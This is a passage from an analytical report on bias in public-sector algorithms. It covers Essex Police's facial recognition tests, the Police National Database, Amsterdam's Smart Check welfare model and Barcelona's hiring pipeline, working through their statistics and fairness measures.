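| True positive rate | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black and white participants | About 10 more Black than white people recognised per 100 of each | 90.8% and 87.6% |
| Difference by ethnicity | Significant | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
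| Men and women | Men recognised more often | 90.3% and 88.4%, not significant |
| People wrongly identified | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3, of whom 2 were Black |
| Black share of the sample | About 25% | 28% |

The studies differ most in how many people the software recognised, and the cause is unclear. NPL's conditions were favourable in some ways. Its 401 participants each walked past about ten times, on bright days, and researchers had asked them not to look down at their phones. Their watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken indoors the same day. Even so, the true positive rate ranged from 84% at one Oxford Street session to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, so conditions clearly matter. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, suggested that the force bring both teams together to work out why their results differed.

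### Whether the results conflict

NPL's p-value of 0.23 is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the true rates were equal, so it does not establish that they are equal. Judging by NPL's standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and white participants runs from about −1 to 7 percentage points. A test this precise would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

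At a threshold of 40, the software recognised Black participants on 97.4% of passes and white participants on 94.2%. This 3.2-point gap is the same as at 55, but at 40 the effect of ethnicity was statistically significant (p = 0.043). Recognition rates near 100% vary less from person to person, so a gap of a given size is easier to distinguish from chance.

A single test across many groups can also miss a large gap between two of them. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men on 94.3% of passes and white men on 86.5%. NPL's test of all six combinations of ethnicity and sex gave a p-value of 0.15. A direct comparison of Black men and white men would be significant, even after correction for the 15 possible pairs. But part of this gap may come from location, because more Black participants attended the Piccadilly Circus session, where recognition was best.

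The studies may have measured the same tendency. If the software in Chelmsford recognised 55% of Black participants and 45% of white ones, the odds of recognition would be about 1.5 times as high for Black participants, compared with 1.4 times in NPL's data. When a system recognises nearly everybody, a similar difference in odds produces a smaller gap in percentage points.

### What a handful of false alerts can establish

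Both studies found very few false alerts. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, which the Cambridge researchers considered "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each error was equally likely to fall on any participant, independently of the others, the chance that at least four of the six would fall on Black participants is

> 15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 3.8%

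That is suggestive, but it depends heavily on one person. With three Black participants out of six, the corresponding chance would be 17%. The errors may also not be independent, because one watchlist photograph can resemble several people. If two of the four alerts came from the same photograph, the evidence would be closer to three out of five, which chance alone would equal or exceed about 10% of the time.

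NPL's test had a similar weakness. At a threshold of 55, the software produced seven false alerts, and the published rates imply that five concerned one Black woman. The other two concerned a Black man and an Asian man. With so few people affected, NPL found no significant difference between ethnic groups. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts involving ten people, and the difference was significant. The false positive rate was 1.71% for Black participants, 0.20% for Asian participants and zero for white participants. The disparity probably still exists at 55, but there are too few alerts to measure it.

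The force makes these results sound more reassuring than they are. Jennings summarises the Cambridge study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a public explanation of the tests, says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark about the four Black participants.

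The disparity could also be different with a real watchlist. NPL's test watchlist contained about 180,000 police photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white people and between women and men. A watchlist with a larger share of Black faces would give Black passers-by more chances of a false match. Essex Police does not usually record the ethnic composition of its watchlists, so it cannot easily check for this.

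### How the verdict changes with the setting

NPL calls a system equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups is inconsequential for the people affected. A difference that is not statistically significant therefore passes automatically. NPL relied on national police guidance for false alerts, which suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000.

The table gives NPL's results for Black and white participants, using the full test watchlist:

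| Threshold | True positive rate, Black and white | False positive rate, Black and white |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% and 94% | 6.98% and 0.30% |
| 45 | 96% and 92% | 3.52% and 0.12% |
| 50 | 93% and 90% | 1.71% and 0.00% |
| 55 | 91% and 88% | 0.54% and 0.00% |
| 60 | 88% and 85% | 0.18% and 0.00% |
| 63 | 84% and 81% | 0.00% and 0.00% |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 63 eliminated false alerts in this test, but it also caused the system to miss more people on the watchlist and barely changed the gap in true positive rates. NPL's data give little support to Essex Police's suggestion that a lower threshold may reduce bias in correct identifications.

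The size of the watchlist matters too, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. NPL assumed that a watchlist a tenth as large would produce a tenth as many false alerts. Here are its verdicts, with the expected false positive rates for Black women, the group with the highest rates:

| Threshold | Watchlist of 18,000 | Watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 375, not equitable | 1 in 3,750, equitable |
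| 45 | 1 in 200, not equitable | 1 in 2,000, equitable |
| 40 | 1 in 98, not equitable | 1 in 980, not equitable |

At a threshold of 50, the same software passes with the smaller watchlist and fails with the larger one. Black women are at the same relative disadvantage in both cases, but NPL considers this too rare to matter with the smaller watchlist. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 photographs, so by this standard the force could use a threshold of 50 or even 45.

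Published summaries of the NPL test differ on which thresholds it covered. The force lists 55, 60 and 65 as equitable. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists the assessed thresholds as 63, 55 and 50, which matches the NPL report's main findings. The NPL report also describes the software as equitable at 60 and at 61 or above, but gives no separate result for 65. Jennings quotes a sentence about 65 that is not in the published version, so the force may have been working from an earlier draft. All the accounts give the same verdict at 55.

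Essex Police makes a more serious error about the risk to the public on its website, where it gives the likelihood of a false alert as "less than 0.2%", or fewer than one per 57,000 faces. These figures don't match, because 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage fits NPL's result for 180,000 photographs, while one per 57,000 is NPL's estimate for 1,800.

### Whether being recognised more often is a harm

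A higher true positive rate for Black people directly affects only those on a watchlist. False alerts can affect Black passers-by who are not on one. NPL treats false alerts as the greater concern because they can lead an officer to stop someone. Headlines about cameras "targeting" Black people obscure the difference between true and false alerts.

The gap means unequal enforcement among people who are wanted. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white suspects, all wanted for similar offences, walk past the cameras, and the software recognises 55 of the Black suspects and 45 of the white suspects. If officers arrest everyone it recognises, 55% of those arrested will be Black, although the two groups were the same size. Bland told Wilding and Booth that a greater chance of identification for Black offenders "warrants further investigation".

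Such a bias could affect whole groups, even if no individual suspect has a right to escape arrest because software failed to recognise them. The Data Ethics Committee (2025) discussed the concern that it could distort crime statistics. Essex Police uses crime statistics and intelligence to compile watchlists, so more arrests of Black suspects could also lead to more Black people on future lists.

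Being recognized helps a missing person, so the disadvantage falls on the groups the software misses more often. If the Cambridge result holds for children, the cameras are more likely to miss a white missing child than a Black one. They are also more likely to miss women than men. Victims of crime also have an interest in the police finding the suspect, whatever the suspect's race. Both interests are reasons to improve recognition for the groups the software misses most.

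### The pause and the decision to resume

Essex Police paused its use of the system on August 26, 2025, and has given two explanations. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days. The force has publicly linked it to the Cambridge study, which had found a potential bias. Both may have contributed. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published an audit of the force.

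The force's website attributes all four false alerts it has recorded to poor-quality watchlist images, but Jennings's details do not fully support this. One of the August images was of reasonable quality, and its match scored 55.19, just over the threshold. Another, a side view of a missing child, was more than twice the recommended file size. Its match with the wrong person scored 75.46. NPL's test had produced no false alerts above 61, but its watchlist photographs of participants were taken face-on, and its other images came from custody records. A threshold that eliminates false alerts in a test may therefore not eliminate them with the photographs the police have.

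During the pause, Corsight adjusted its algorithm to reduce the gap in correct identifications. The software now also rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. Essex Police then asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, about the threshold, which the Cambridge researchers had recommended lowering. Taylor advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders more often. With the threshold lowered to 51, the system would identify another 1.7% of people on the watchlist, but he doubted that this was worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

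That increase appears to refer to NPL's watchlist of 180,000. On a list of 2,000, it would be roughly one extra false alert for every 39,000 passes. The case for keeping the threshold at 55 is therefore weaker than it looks from the figures, at least if the main aim is to find more people. The force kept that setting, saying it had used both studies and that the setting delivered "an equitable policing response".

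Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, accused the force of accepting the company's claims without checking them and using a system it had not tested. The force had carried out a local test with police officers before the launch, but the independent studies came later. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that experts had criticised an earlier impact assessment for relying on tests of other companies' algorithms. The force had planned to use a threshold of 0.6 or above, which came from NPL's test of software made by NEC.

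Computer Weekly also reported that NIST, the US standards institute, held no information supporting the accuracy figures Corsight attributed to it. Jennings still cites such figures, which put the false match rate at 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. Jennings presents the difference of 0.0006 as evidence of even treatment, but the rate for Black women is more than twice the rate for white women.

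Deployments resumed in April 2026. By late July, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the force had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments. The system produced 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches. At NPL's estimated rate for a watchlist of 1,800, that many scans would produce about six false matches. The result is good evidence that false alerts are rare in use, if the force records them all, though one deployment record on its website lists an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert.

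The earlier operating record is less consistent. Jennings gives four false alerts among 2.59 million faces over 76 deployments, while the website gives the same number of alerts and deployments but "more than 108,000" faces. The smaller total would mean about 1,400 faces per deployment, which is hard to believe when a single deployment in Southend scanned 39,401. The false alert rate is 1 in 27,000 using the smaller total and 1 in 650,000 using the larger.

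None of these results address the disparity that Cambridge found. To calculate a true positive rate, the force would need to know who on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, and it told the ethics committee that it cannot determine this. Its own review of past deployments found no disparity in what happened after an alert, but the Cambridge disparity is in who triggers one. The force now plans to review alerts and outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity every quarter, which would show changes in the mix of people identified but not how many in each group the system missed. Repeated tests with actors could measure that directly.

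### The Police National Database

Police also use facial recognition after an event, for example to compare a face from a shop's security camera with police photographs. The Police National Database lets forces across the country share intelligence (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). The National Physical Laboratory evaluated the database's search algorithm, made by Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

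At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. This rate is the share of searches for people not in the database in which the software suggests a wrong match. Wilding and Booth describe a man arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, 100 miles away, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

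Police leaders raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and the leaders reversed the change.

The fall in potential matches does not show how many correct identifications the police lost, because a potential match can be the wrong person. To compare the two settings, the police would need to know how many of the extra leads were correct, and how many innocent people in each group came under suspicion because of the incorrect ones. Investigators notice at once when searches stop producing leads, but a person whose photograph wrongly appears in a search may never find out.

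Reversing the change was a decision about fairness, even though the algorithm stayed the same, because it increased the risk of false matches for Black and Asian people in return for more leads. The argument for that trade-off may be good in a murder investigation and much weaker for shoplifting, but a single national threshold applies the same trade-off to both.

### Who controls the setting

Under Essex Police's published procedure (2026), an authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above, sets the minimum threshold for each deployment. The threshold should ordinarily be at or above the level where tests detect no bias, but the officer can set it lower if they record their reasons. In urgent cases, an inspector can authorise a deployment. Jennings, who assessed the threshold's fairness in the force's equality assessment, is also one of the authorising officers who can set it.

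The officers who compile the watchlist also control its size, which is another part of the setting. If they expanded the list from 1,800 photographs to 18,000 with the threshold at 50, NPL's verdict would change from equitable to not equitable without any change to the software.

Corsight controls the algorithm itself, and results for one algorithm do not carry over to another. NPL's earlier test of NEC's software used the same footage but produced a different ranking of the groups. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, NEC's software recognised Asian women best and Black women least well, though the rates were close. Corsight's software recognised white men least well. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of technology, told MPs that the NEC test was "a snapshot of a single version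 of a single system".

The same limit applies to updates. The ethics committee's minutes indicate that both teams had reported their results by the time it discussed Corsight's adjustments to the algorithm. If Essex now uses the adjusted algorithm, neither study measured the version in use. A guarantee for this system would have to specify the software version, the threshold and the maximum size of the watchlist, and require a new test whenever the company or the police depart from those conditions.

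## A live pilot: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam tested a welfare screening model called Smart Check for bias and then repaired it. The repaired model passed a second test, but in a 2023 pilot on live applications it wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and the city abandoned it.

Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a methodology published by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the reporters its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The reporters therefore had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city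 could not reproduce its split between training and test data, and its new results for the repaired model differed slightly from those in its earlier bias report.

### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article.

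Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt more than catching fraudsters, because recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

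Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

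### How the model scored an application

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which makes it relatively easy to see how each feature affects a score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

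The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using a label that recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. It consulted Sennay Ghebreab's lab at the University of Amsterdam. Ghebreab warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to treat that group as more likely to commit fraud.

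Past investigations also differ from ordinary applications because someone had already found the people investigated suspicious. More than half of the training records had a positive label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

City employees made the decision on each flagged application. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged application merits investigation, a second investigates it if so, and a third makes the decision. A wrong flag could therefore lead to anything from a brief check of the paperwork to a full investigation.

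### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the fraction of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that an unfounded investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should bear that burden equally. It considered the false discovery rate but rejected it as too focused on how efficiently the model found problems.

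The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because it requires true outcomes only for flagged applications, which staff check anyway.

But honest applicants can face different risks even when the false positive share is equal across groups. Suppose 50% of applications from one group are sound, compared with 80% from another, and the model wrongly flags 10% of all applicants in each group. An honest applicant then has a 20% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 12.5% chance in the second, yet the model would meet the city's fairness criterion.

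### Consulting the people affected

In late 2021, before testing the first model for bias, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that Smart Check "affects the fundamental rights of citizens" and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure covers only fraud, but the city also wanted to find honest mistakes, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

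The council also objected to particular features, including year of birth, which it considered discriminatory. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development, but Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start." The council influenced the design, but the city did not accept its main recommendation.

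Elected politicians had little chance to influence Smart Check. The city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking for its approval. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because he thought its members feared another scandal.

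### Four measures of the first model

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

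Lighthouse Reports published four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but the size of the disparity varied. Their false positive rate was 70% higher, while their false positive share was 29% higher. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

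These figures also reveal the base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were not investigation-worthy:

> Non-Dutch: 17.68/43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%
>
> Dutch: 13.70/25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%

Subtracting the false positive share from the selection rate gives the share of each group that the model flagged correctly. Dividing that by the base rate gives true positive rates of 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch applicants. The model therefore caught a larger share of the investigation-worthy applications from non-Dutch applicants, but also wrongly flagged a larger share of their sound ones. The identity behind the COMPAS dispute shows that, given these base rates, the false positive rate would still have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants if the two groups had equal true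 positive rates and equal positive predictive values.

Base rates of 60% and 47% are close to the share of positive labels in the training records and far above the rates one would expect among ordinary applicants. They also reflect officials' judgements about which applications deserved investigation. If officials were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the 13-point difference would come from the officials' suspicion.

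### Reweighting the training records

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They tried reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others.

An invented set of 1,000 records illustrates a common version of the method. Of 600 records for people with a Western nationality, 240 (40%) are investigation-worthy. Of 400 for people with a non-Western nationality, 260 (65%) are. Overall, 500 of the 1,000 records, or 50%, are investigation-worthy. The method then works as follows:

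1. For each combination of group and label, divide the label's share among all records by its share within that group. An investigation-worthy record from a non-Western applicant gets a weight of 0.50/0.65 = 0.77.
2. Do the same for the other three combinations, as in the table below.
3. Train the model again, multiplying each record's influence by its weight.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
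|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |

Half of the weighted records in each group are now investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to count a feature as grounds for investigation merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. Amsterdam changed the weights in the same directions.

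Reweighting does not directly equalise the false positive share, so the city had to test the new model. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city had not tried to correct the other disparities, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women.

Lighthouse Reports found that the first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. A city spokesperson said that the city's bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

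Before the pilot, the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had also reviewed and approved the project. By then, internal tests had suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city's entry in the Algorithm Register had stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

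### Whether the repair had to widen other gaps

Reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports calls such a result mathematically guaranteed and compares it to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

That goes further than the proofs, which leave room to narrow several gaps at once without widening any. Suppose the city had kept the first model and cancelled a random fifth of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. The gaps, in percentage points, would have changed as follows:

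| Measure | Gap with the first model | Gap after cancelling a fifth of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 3.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same, because cancelling flags at random removes correct and incorrect ones in equal proportion. This would be a poor policy, because it would treat people differently by nationality and miss one in five of the applications from non-Dutch applicants that the model had correctly flagged for investigation. But it disproves the claim that some other gap must grow.

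Amsterdam's false discovery gap probably grew because reweighting tends to lower the scores of applications that resemble those of non-Western applicants, so only the most suspicious remain flagged and a larger share of those flags are correct. It also tends to raise the scores of applications that resemble those of Western applicants, which adds less suspicious cases and makes a smaller share of the flags correct. Flags on Dutch applicants were already less reliable, so reweighting would widen the gap. The wider gap for parents also resulted from this particular repair and was not mathematically unavoidable.

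### What happened in the pilot

During the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and flags could now have consequences for applicants. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first model's bias.

The model did not deliver the expected efficiency either. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while investigated applications were about as likely to merit investigation as under the old process. The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives had fallen, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

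These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the model flags more applications and is right about as often as before, the number of false positives rises. For example, 100 flags that are right half the time produce 50 false positives, while 150 flags that are right 52% of the time produce 72. The city's evaluation might have meant that false positives fell as a share of flags, as they do in this example.

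The sources also disagree about when the pilot ran and what caseworkers did during it:

| Source | Pilot dates in 2023 | Role of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse Reports | June to August | The model fully replaced the old screening |
| Pulitzer Center | Planned to start in March | A human reviewed the same applications |
| Algorithm Register | April to July | Staff checked the applications that the model flagged |
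| openresearch.amsterdam | April to August | The model supported staff in deciding what to investigate |

The finding that the model was no better than caseworkers is weaker than it would be after a side-by-side test. In such a test, caseworkers would have screened every application without seeing the model's answer, so the city could have compared the two on the same people. The register's description suggests that caseworkers only checked the model's flags, in which case the city had to compare the pilot with earlier caseworker decisions about different applicants. Lighthouse Reports states that a direct comparison was impossible.

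According to most accounts, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to fall 2024, but also places it nearly a year after the reporting began in 2023, so 2024 is probably a mistake.

### Why the results changed

Excessive flagging is the easiest problem to explain. About half of the training records were investigation-worthy, so if the scores were calibrated to those records, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance. Among ordinary applications the chance would be much lower. Suppose that 7% are investigation-worthy, the share that caseworkers used to flag, and that these applications otherwise resemble the ones in the training data. The odds for a score of 0.56 then change from 0.56/0.44 to

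> (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. The true base rate is unknown, but the city was clearly using a threshold suited to a much more suspicious set of applications. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have fixed this problem easily.

A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags overall, but not necessarily the disparities between groups. The nationality disparity may have been caused by the reweighting itself, which compensated for a difference between groups in the training records. If Western and non-Western applicants differed less in the pilot than in those records, the same adjustment would have been too strong and could have reversed the bias.

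The result for sex is harder to explain by overcorrection for nationality. In the test after reweighting, the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. Something else probably changed between the test and the pilot. The pilot covered people who applied at least a year later, and their circumstances may have differed in ways that affected men's and women's scores. This would be distribution shift, but the published results do not show which characteristics changed.

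The investigators' judgements could also have contributed, because they determined which flags counted as wrong. The city found that caseworkers, like the model in the pilot, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Investigators may have cleared people in these groups more readily, which would add to the groups' recorded false positives whether a caseworker or the model had flagged them. But investigators also judged the first model's flags, and those results went in the opposite direction. The city could have tested this explanation by having several investigators assess the same applications without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality.

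### How much of the gap could be chance

The pilot was also small. Lighthouse Reports gives the difference between women and men as a ratio, and its margin of error depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table assumes 800 women and 800 men and shows three possibilities, each with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the ratio |
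|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 0.81 to 1.83 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.01 to 1.47 |

In the first two cases, the data would be compatible with equal treatment. Under these assumptions, the gap is statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of men. Even then, the true disparity could range from negligible to nearly 50%. An uneven split between women and men or a correction for testing several groups would widen the intervals.

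This uncertainty fits the city's view that its bias analysis was inconclusive. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications. If the true rates were 10% and 12.2%, a sample of that size would have had about a 60% to 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the extra testing would also have exposed those applicants to a model the city suspected of bias.

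The test after reweighting needs the same caution, because part of the repair's apparent success may be due to chance. The developers chose the repair after seeing the bias in the pre-pilot results, and the reporters' data cover both versions of the model on the pre-pilot applications.

### Whether the pilot succeeded

The pilot can be seen as a success for careful testing, because it revealed problems that the earlier tests and reviews had missed, and the city ended the project instead of adopting the model permanently. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, told the reporters that finding a workable system requires trial and error, and that mistakes are part of that process. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, although the first figure is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work.

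Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, thought the city should never have tried the model on real people. Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to such women in particular neighbourhoods, a problem known as fairness gerrymandering. In November 2023 he formally recommended ending the project. He argued that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

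De Zwart also objects to judging people's future behaviour from data about the past, and better tests would not resolve that objection. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International, which takes a similar view, wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and wants agencies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would instead allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions.

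The pilot supports part of de Zwart's argument. The city had no good evidence that the model found problems better than caseworkers did, so there was little benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. The pilot does not show that every such model would fail, because some of Smart Check's problems, including the threshold, had known remedies. As IJmker pointed out, bias tests can't settle the political question of whether a city should profile applicants at all.

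### Returning to caseworkers

After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to a process that, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups the model had disadvantaged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and said her council had always maintained this.

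The city held the model to a much stricter standard than its caseworkers. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No finite test could have provided that certainty, and the caseworkers would not have met the standard either. There are arguments for being stricter with a model, because it applies the same mistake to everyone and officials may find it easier to use it to avoid responsibility, but they don't justify leaving the caseworkers' bias unaddressed.

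A fair comparison would also have to count the people affected. If caseworkers wrongly flag 4% of men and 5% of women, women are 25% more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12% of women, that figure falls to 20%, but more than twice as many people of each sex face an unfounded check. Smart Check increased investigations, so comparing only the ratios would make it look better than it was.

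The comparison with caseworkers could still have been useful after the city dropped the model, because it revealed a problem in the process the city continued to use. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed publication several times by June 2025.

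## Operating records of hiring, advertising and health systems

Systems in regular use leave much larger records than Amsterdam's pilot did, so chance affects the results less. The results can still mislead if the measure poorly matches what people need from the system. A hiring service in Barcelona, Meta's delivery of housing ads and a widely used health-care algorithm each did well on a reasonable measure while access to jobs, ads or care stayed unequal.

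### Seven stages of hiring in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for ten jobs appears ten times. The process has seven stages:

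1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

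The software runs in stages 4 and 5, and people make choices before and after those stages. An audit of the software alone, as in New York, would miss those choices.

At the end of the process, women and men look nearly equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold. The shortlisting rates look different:

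| Entries compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

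The gap also varied by sector. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of shortlisted ones, so they were shortlisted at less than half the rate of men. In health care, women made up 70.7% of matched candidates, and their share was 4.9 points higher among shortlisted ones.

Part of the disparity arose before anyone drew up a shortlist. The vacancies matched with women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for those matched with men. Women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, so the kinds of work that women and men do cannot fully explain the difference. Even if women and men had been shortlisted at equal rates, women would have competed for lower-paid jobs.

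### How an average hides a gap

Suppose an agency considers 1,000 women and 1,000 men for two kinds of job:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-paid jobs | 72 of 600 (12%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Better-paid jobs | 28 of 400 (7%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All jobs | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The overall impact ratio is 1, but for better-paid jobs it is 0.7, and men get more than twice as many places on those shortlists. Women's advantage in lower-paid jobs balances the overall ratio but does not offset the difference in pay.

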